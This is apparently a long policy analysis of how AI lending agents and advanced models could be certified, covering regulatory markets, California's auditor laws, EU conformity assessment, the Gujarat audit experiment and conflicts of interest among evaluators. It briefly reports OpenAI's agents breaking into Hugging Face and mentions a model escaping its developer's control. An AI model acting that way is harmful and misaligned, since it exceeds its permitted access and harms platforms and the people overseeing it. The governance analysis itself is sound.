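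Private certifiers face pressure too, mostly from their customers. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal help against both kinds of pressure. Signed thresholds would help a little more. If a regulator met the banks and a week later lowered the externality threshold from 70 to 60, anyone could compare the old and new files and their dates.

### When the regulator is the single point of failure

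If one authority signs the rules for a whole country, its mistakes affect everyone there. Saparning says that regulators should be able to tighten thresholds without the operators' cooperation, and that a system that falls below them should lose its authorisation automatically. If the supervisor raised the externality threshold from 70 to 80 without notice, the bank's agent and every other lending agent that scored in the seventies would stop. The supervisor could avoid this by signing new thresholds months before they take effect and keeping immediate changes for emergencies.

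ADAS also lets insurers and infrastructure operators end an authorisation, which protects the public if the regulator is slow or captured by the industry. But three parties can then stop a sound system by mistake. If each wrongly revoked one certificate in a hundred every year, independently of the others, the bank's annual risk of a wrongful shutdown would rise from 1% to about 3%.

An outage raises the opposite problem. Under AULA, an interlock that loses contact with the control plane keeps applying its last instructions until a time limit expires, so, like an AIGA agent working offline, it could miss an order to stop. Someone has to set that limit, and a supervisor worried about a runaway agent will want a shorter one than a bank worried about a broken server.

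## Licensed private certifiers

A regulator that cannot examine 1,600 versions of lending agents a year can license private firms to do it and examine only the firms. The regulator signs a list of licensed certifiers, each of which signs the results for its own clients. California has gone part of the way towards such a system, and the EU is setting one up for a small group of AI products.

### Regulatory markets

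Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on legal and regulatory design, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, first published their version of this idea in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe how it would work:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustifiable disadvantage.
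2. Private firms apply for a licence and show that their services achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed firm, but each company chooses which one.
4. The government keeps the market competitive and honest, and can withdraw the licence of a firm that doesn't deliver.

Hadfield and Clark call these firms private regulators because the firms would do more than certify. They could write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They could also build new technology, such as tools that automatically sample a bank's transactions and audit the performance of its AI systems.

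Suppose the government decided that a lender may refuse creditworthy women at most 1.2 times as often as creditworthy men. A private regulator connected to the lender's systems could send the lender's AI agent daily test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and have people recheck a sample of real refusals. Because the regulator would see decisions as the agent made them, it could also confirm that each day's log was accurate, which an auditor who visits once a year could not.

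Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, keep this design but change some of the argument. In 2023 they mainly criticised industry self-regulation, whereas they now object to governments leaving technical standards to industry, because many choices in those standards are about values. They add a discussion of China and suggest that countries could recognise each other's test results. Certifiers would not have to repeat the same test in each country, but each country would depend on the others' checks, as browsers in the EU depend on the national authorities that approve issuers of website certificates.

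Governments would audit private regulators as well as license them. This is the most important change because a licence application shows only what a firm promises to do, and an audit is needed to check whether the firm did it.

Auditing by outcomes is difficult when the harm is rare. A private regulator with ten clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident every year, has a 90% chance of seeing no accidents in ten years. A careless competitor whose ten clients each run a 1 in 100 risk still has a 37% chance of seeing none. The government could not reliably tell the two apart by counting accidents, so for the most dangerous systems it would have to inspect their methods, which takes the technical knowledge it hoped private regulators would provide. Lending produces far more data, though nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Hadfield and Clark accept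 that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

### California's register of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If the bank lent in California, a firm that checked the bank's review procedure against state law would have to register, but a firm that only measured how many of the bank's loans went bad would not.

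Registration does not require an examination. The auditor pays a fee and lists the laws it audits under, its certifications and the standards it applies. The agency gives it a number, publishes the information and must state that registration is not an endorsement. The law is stricter about how auditors behave once they have registered:

- An auditor may not assess a system or control that it helped to design, build or run for the client.
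- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The auditor must keep its reports and the evidence behind them for at least ten years.
- It may not stop its employees from reporting misconduct to the authorities, or punish them for it.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can accept a job with the client the day after finishing the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

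The client receives a report on the audit's scope, results, limitations and possible remedies. Under limitations, the auditor must describe anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. For example, if the auditor had no independent count of the bank's applications, it would have to say so, and a reader would know that the log might be missing some.

The report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law in conducting the audit, but this statement does not confirm that the client's system complies. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register, but only after written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct or contest the matter.

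### Independent verification organisations

The second law creates a voluntary tier for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. By January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. Grounds for suspension include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

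In conformity assessment terms, this status resembles accreditation, because it is a finding of competence that auditors don't need in order to work. Registration under AB 1405 is closer to a licence, because auditors can't legally work without it, although the agency makes no finding about their skill.

Neither law requires a company to have an audit, which is the largest difference from regulatory markets. The laws also give the public no way to see which systems have passed, so a customer of the bank could check that an auditor exists but could not see its findings. Auditors give their reports to the client, and each IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, governance and funding but not its findings on particular systems.

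### What an audit is worth in court

Companies may still want an audit because it could help them in lawsuits. An early draft of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, covered cases where a certified AI system caused personal injury or property damage. The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

The enacted law provides only that an audit following the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that an AI system caused harm. Mondaq considers the exact meaning unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

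The new wording covers any kind of harm, so the bank could cite its audit if a refused applicant sued. It also refers only to an audit having taken place, whatever its result, so a company that ignored the auditor's findings could cite its audit too. But the applicant's lawyer could then ask for the report, and a list of faults that the bank knew about and didn't fix would be damaging. This seems better than the draft, because the audit helps a company mainly when the company has acted on it.

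### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November report

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Both are more than a year earlier than the law requires, but the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

The order also asked the agency to consult national experts on stronger measures and to report by 16 November. The questions included whether IVO staff should work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, whether IVOs should check those companies' safety frameworks, and whether the state should verify that a model can be shut down. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four advisers, including Hadfield.

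The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a system much closer to regulatory markets than the September laws are. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing of companies' systems during training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. The state, rather than an IVO, could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court would review the order afterwards.

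CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that IVOs could lose their licences for insufficient independence or technical skill. The experts also want California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. But it would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on to pay for better testing technology. Auditors could still compete for the state's assignments, but on whatever criteria the state used to choose them.

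The proposals have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January. The governor's announcement refers to all AI companies, but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Under the narrower version, the company that supplied the bank's model would need an IVO and the bank would not.

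### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU has long used private certifiers for products such as lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act adopts the same system. A national authority designates a firm as a notified body after checking its independence and competence, and can later restrict or withdraw the designation. Notified bodies may not design or sell the systems they assess.

Few AI systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses need certification from a notified body. The bank's agent does not, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves and sign their own declaration of conformity. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. Even their providers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Most of those standards are not yet in place, and unless they arrive in time, all these providers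 will need a notified body before December 2027.

BSI, the UK standards body that also certifies companies, opened a pilot for biometric systems on 14 October. It reviews the provider's technical documentation and quality management, and where applicable the model and its data. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI is still seeking designation, the government's permission to carry out the official assessment. Until BSI is designated, the pilot can prepare a provider for that assessment but cannot replace it. In March, the Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, as competent to do the same work, but DEKRA had not announced a designation either.

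BSI launched two other schemes on the same day. One tests finished applications built on language models for problems such as wrong answers and toxic output. The other assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product that doesn't need a mandatory assessment, such as the bank's agent. If the bank passed, it would receive a certificate, a technical report and the right to show a BSI mark. None of these would prove compliance with the AI Act, although a customer who saw the mark might easily think it did.

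### Autonomy certificates for agents

These schemes assess companies and products. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate for one property of an agent, how far it can act without its user. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The right-hand column applies these levels to lending.

| Level | User's role | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
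| L1 | Operator | An employee handles the application and asks the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent handles the application and asks the employee for advice |
| L4 | Approver | The agent decides, but an employee must approve each refusal |
| L5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the employee can only watch or switch it off |

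The certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. To obtain a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the case claims, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, the issuer asks for a new version of the agent or the case.

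Any change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. If the bank gave its agent a tool for editing customer records, it would have to apply again, though the issuer could speed up the review of a minor change. That suits a lender that updates its agent four times a year, provided someone notices each change, but the proposal doesn't specify how a verifier would do so. The issuer could put digests of the agent's instructions and configuration in the certificate, so that software could compare them with the running version.

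Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If not, the tester adds the kind of help that an L4 user gives, then an L3 user, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

The result depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose the lending agent decides 82% of test cases correctly alone and 91% when an employee approves or rejects its decisions. It is an L5 agent if the required rate is 80% and an L4 agent if the rate is 90%. A stricter test makes the same agent look less autonomous, which is awkward for a certificate meant to cap autonomy. The certificate concerns how much freedom the developer gave the agent, but the sketch measures how much help the agent needs, so the issuer would do better to check directly whether the agent ever sends a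 refusal without approval.

Even a reliable L4 certificate would not show that the bank's employees read the files before approving refusals. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the open problems at that level.

### Assurance levels for audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, proposes grading audits instead of AI agents. Its four AI Assurance Levels apply to audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

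In the bank example, a low level might mean that the auditor spent two weeks reading logs the bank had selected, and a high level that it had permanent access to the payment system and the website's count of applications. The level describes how far a reader can rely on the findings, so an agent that behaved badly could receive a damning report at the highest level. California requires auditors to describe their limitations, which gives readers similar information, but in prose that is harder to compare.

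### Signed files and written reports

None of these schemes yet produces a certificate that software could read and whose signature it could check.

| Scheme | What the certifier issues | Use to a verifier's software |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 audit | Report with a signed, dated statement | The law sets no file format and does not require a digital signature |
| BSI's biometric pilot | Preparatory assessment, and formal certificates only after designation | BSI has announced no machine-readable version |
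| BSI's language-model test | Evaluation report | None |
| BSI's risk assessment | Certificate, report and mark | None without a signed version of the certificate |
| Autonomy certificate | Digital document stored with the agent's metadata | Other agents can read it, but the proposal includes no signature scheme |
| AVERI's levels | Grade for an audit | A grade is easy to encode, but it needs a signed file to carry it |

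California could close much of this gap without a new law. The agency must already publish a unique number for every registered auditor, and it may adopt regulations to carry out AB 1405. If it also published each auditor's public key and current status in a format that software can read, the register would work as a trust list. Auditors could then sign a short file for each audit that gives the system's name and version, the scope, the result and a digest of the full report, which could itself stay confidential.

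The status field would need a third entry, such as "under investigation", besides "registered" and "removed". An auditor can contest its removal, so a dishonest one may stay on the register for months. The third entry would let a cautious verifier ask for a second opinion in the meantime.

### Expertise and competition

Hadfield and Clark think that better tools for checking AI are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them. A private certifier can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and it has a reason to invest if a cheaper or more accurate test wins it customers. Having several certifiers also limits the damage from a mistake, because if one misreads a rule, only its own clients get the wrong answer.

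Whether competition improves the tests depends on how the government defines the required outcome. The bank's agent did much better on approval rates for men and women than on wrongful refusals. If the law only bans unjustified disadvantage, one certifier can choose to test approval rates and another wrongful refusals, and the bank, which pays for the certification, will prefer the first. If the government specifies both the measure and the threshold, certifiers can compete only on price and accuracy.

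The second approach is safer, but someone in government then has to understand the measures well enough to choose one. Regulatory markets therefore reduce the expertise a state needs but don't eliminate it.

### Capacity and cost

Licensing moves the work from the regulator to private certifiers but doesn't reduce it. A regulator would need 73 full-time assessors for 400 lenders. A dozen certifiers would need about six each, and someone would still have to find and train them.

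Certifiers can save time when their clients use the same model. Suppose fifty banks build agents on one model, and each assessment takes ten days, six of them spent testing the model itself. A certifier that tests the model only once needs 206 days for all fifty banks instead of 500. But an error in that test would affect all fifty certificates.

Losing a certifier would also add work for the others. If a certifier with twenty lending clients lost its licence, its competitors would need 200 working days to re-examine those clients' agents, which would take five assessors eight weeks. If certification were required by law, the regulator would need a phased timetable like the one Google set for ending trust in Symantec's certificates.

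The fee falls hardest on small companies. At an illustrative 1,500 euros a day, four assessments a year would cost the bank 60,000 euros. If its agent lent the full 200,000 euros every day, the fee would be less than 0.1% of the amount lent in a year. For a lender that makes 2 million euros in loans a year, it would be 3%, which could be most of its profit. A certifier could charge small lenders less for a standard agent that it had already tested elsewhere.

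Tests of the most advanced models cost far more. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. METR ran its analysis on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A certifier without free access would have to pass the cost on to its clients or test less.

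Supervising the certifiers also costs money, and AB 1405 allows the agency to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If supervision cost an illustrative 3 million dollars a year and fifty auditors split the cost equally, each would pay 60,000 dollars. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university group with two AI specialists probably could not, and the state would lose some of the expertise and competition it wanted. The November report proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to help fund a public computing service. If that service gave small auditors cheap computing power, it could bring some of them back into the market.

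## What happens when the certified party pays the certifier

Even when the government licenses certifiers, the bank usually chooses one and pays its fee, which was 60,000 euros a year in the earlier example. If the certifier fails the lending agent, the bank can hire a competitor. If it passes an agent that wrongly refuses women, the harm falls on those women, most of whom never find out, and any lawsuit comes years later.

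Suppose the certifier has twenty such clients, so it earns 1.2 million euros a year, and the regulator withdraws the licence of any certifier it catches signing a false certificate. Signing one for the bank keeps a fee of 60,000 euros but puts the 1.2 million at risk, so signing is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. If most of the clients expect leniency, honesty costs the certifier far more than one fee, because being strict would lose it most of its income anyway. A certifier that has decided on the result in advance can also skip the tests and charge less than its honest competitors.

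### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under these incentives for years. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

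Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement for two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

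1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

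Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit. Auditors also reported too few very low readings, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real measurement at a clean plant. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

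The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Almost all of the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one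 and a half times the limit.

The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the paper itself found no significant fall in air pollution.

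Because the researchers tested the four changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution rose sharply at plants under the new rules when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. The test lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

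The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" because nobody should have expected honest reports from it, and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small works such as school buildings. The old system is a fair comparison for AI, though, because companies now mostly choose and pay their own auditors.

Gujarat made the change permanent. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the state's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the results. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee and upload their reports.

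### Trust seals

A lenient certifier can also attract the clients who least deserve a certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe was paid only when it granted a seal, and it relied mainly on applicants' statements about themselves.

Edelman compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

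A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site less on seeing it. The problem seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour.

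TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be a bad sign if enough untrustworthy sites applied. A stronger defence is that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as how much email a site sends. Edelman accepts this but argues that visitors take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

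TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. By its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal programme, also charged the sites it certified, but it examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local business association. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample failed SiteAdvisor's tests. That is too few sites for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that a certifier can take its clients' money and still be careful. The detailed checks left BBBOnLine with a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

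### Credit ratings before 2008

Critics of paid certification most often cite the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The losses came years later and fell mostly on other people.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged such securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

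Credit rating agencies had official recognition, but that licence alone did not keep them honest. In 2008 an agreement with New York's attorney general required them to collect payment up front. This made it harder for a bank to pay only for a rating it liked, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

### The dispute over a market for AI auditors

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that in June 2025 proposed licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), which California has since written into law. He argues that leaving the tests to licensed experts would keep the technical findings out of politics. He also thinks the licence would protect against capture. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act,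 a bill introduced in Congress in July that includes IVOs.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects licensed auditors that must win clients to apply the minimum standard the government allows and compete on speed and price. Buyers won't necessarily demand stricter audits. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people other than the buyer, who may see light checks as a sign that the developer concentrated on useful features.

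Scholl also doubts that governments would punish a failing auditor hard enough. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI certifiers could become just as hard to punish, because if one lost its licence, the others would have to re-examine all its clients.

Scholl objects that random assignment, like assignment by officials, would end the competition that is meant to improve the tests. This objection is sound for auditors paid a flat fee. But in the second year in Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate, so auditors had a financial reason to be accurate even though they could not compete for clients.

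This approach works only if someone can repeat the certifier's measurement. A second team could rerun the bank's test applications and check whether the agent refuses as many creditworthy women as the certifier reported. Nobody can rerun a test to check the risk that a highly capable model will one day escape its developer's control, so Scholl's objection remains strong for that risk.

### Who pays AI evaluators

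Most of the organisations that test advanced models are small non-profits. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about thirty this year and raised $40 million.

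METR relies on donations, so it could refuse payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free model access. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to place staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, inside Anthropic to test safeguards. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

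A donor-funded evaluator still needs the company to give it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". A company can therefore influence even an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can withhold access after an unfavourable report.

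More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that addresses both problems. It urges AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggests giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff. If the company then excluded one group as punishment, the others could still report what they found.

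Legislators have started to require access and audits, but they mostly don't regulate who chooses the auditor. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from 2028 Illinois will require advanced-AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. In both cases the audited company can apparently still choose its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

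| Part of the Gujarat reform | Position in AI auditing |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | California's expert report asks the state to consider assigning auditors |
| Payment from a central pool | Anthropic and some policy researchers support it, but no compulsory pool appears to exist |
| Random re-checks | Hadfield and Clark propose government audits of certifiers, and several evaluators at one company could check each other |
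| Pay for accuracy | No AI scheme appears to have adopted it |

Contributions to the pool would have to be compulsory, or a company could stop contributing after a bad report. Whoever managed the money would gain influence over the auditors, so the manager should not also choose them. Assignments should probably last more than a year, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial audits.

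Someone also has to act on honest reports. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that outside evaluations make sense only where regulation requires a response to worrying results, and that they take effort away from passing such regulation. The Gujarat evidence supports the first claim, since the plants that cleaned up were the ones facing serious penalties. The second claim is doubtful, since the Hugging Face investigation, for example, gave legislators a detailed account of a failure.

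### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the company's employees to explain its systems and point out what to examine. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang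 said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

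The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the details, which it may have legal reasons to withhold, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. The three also wrote to ask OpenAI's safety leadership to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, who sides with the researchers, points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

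Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. Written rules on what staff may share would help, as would a contract that lets the evaluator interview them without a manager present. An evaluator that signed a report without such access should say so in the file.

### Whether signed files expose lenient certifiers

Machine-readable certificates would make some dishonest certifiers easier to find. Edelman could expose TRUSTe because TRUSTe published its member list and software could test those sites in bulk. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just under the limit was visible in the auditors' own reports. A regulator that received every lending agent's scores as signed data could check for similar clustering in seconds. If the threshold was 70 and one certifier's twenty clients all scored between 70 and 73, while other certifiers' clients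 scored anywhere from 55 to 90, the regulator would have reason to investigate that certifier.

The pattern would not be proof, because banks might adjust their agents until they just pass. The researchers in Gujarat could rule out the equivalent explanation only because they had the re-checks. Dishonest certifiers who learned about the test could also invent scores that were more spread out.

Signed files also make careless work easier. An auditor in Gujarat had to write a report, whereas software can fill in and sign 1,600 certificates overnight. Symantec's website certificates are a documented case of careless signing. AI certifiers do not yet issue signed files that anyone could compare in this way, so it is not yet known which effect would be stronger.

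Random re-checks would help with both problems. If the regulator repeated 20% of assessments and always recognised a false result, each false certificate would carry a 20% risk of discovery, four times the level at which leniency stops being profitable in the opening example. The re-checks would need about 15 full-time assessors, compared with 73 to assess every version. The assessors would have to test the agent itself, because a false certificate can contain the same data as an honest one.

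## Self-certification by developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act lets the bank assess its own lending agent and sign the declaration itself, without a notified body. This means no certifier is paid to pass the agent, but also that no outsider examines it before launch.

### The EU's internal control procedure

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, match each kind of high-risk system to its procedure. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, employment and the area that covers credit decisions, the provider must use a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. The eighth is biometrics. Annex VI of the Act describes internal control:

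1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, logging, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation.

The procedure consists largely of comparing the system with documents the provider wrote. Other parts of the Act require testing, but nobody else has to repeat the tests.

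The bank, as provider, then signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for compliance. Article 47 calls for a "written machine readable, physical or electronically signed" declaration, which lets the bank issue a digitally signed file that software can read. The bank must keep the declaration up to date and available to the authorities for ten years. Annex V lists what it must contain.

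| Required content | In the bank's declaration | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| System's name, type and an identifying reference | Lending agent, version 4.2, with a digest of its configuration | Whether the running version matches |
| Provider's name and address | The bank | Whether the key belongs to the bank |
| Statements of sole responsibility and of compliance with the Act and data protection law | Standard sentences | Only that they are there |
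| Standards applied | EN 18286, if the bank used it | Whether the Official Journal lists it |
| Notified body and certificate | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Place, date, signatory's name and function, signature | Head of consumer credit | Whether the signature is valid |

The most important entry, the statement of compliance, is a single sentence with no test results to support it. The bank could add the results, or at least a cryptographic digest of its technical documentation, which would let the supervisor tell whether the bank had rewritten the documents after a complaint.

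Legislators did not change this route when they revised the Act in July 2026. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) amends only one paragraph of Article 43, on AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, and leaves Article 47 as it was. The Commission keeps its power to require outside assessment for systems like the bank's.

For now the bank can't get an official outside certificate, because governments designate notified bodies for particular types of system, and biometric systems are the only ones on the list of high-risk uses that qualify. Unlike the provider of a biometric system, the bank may use internal control without applying any harmonised standard. It can therefore decide for itself what effective human oversight means in lending, which no harmonised standard covered in mid-October.

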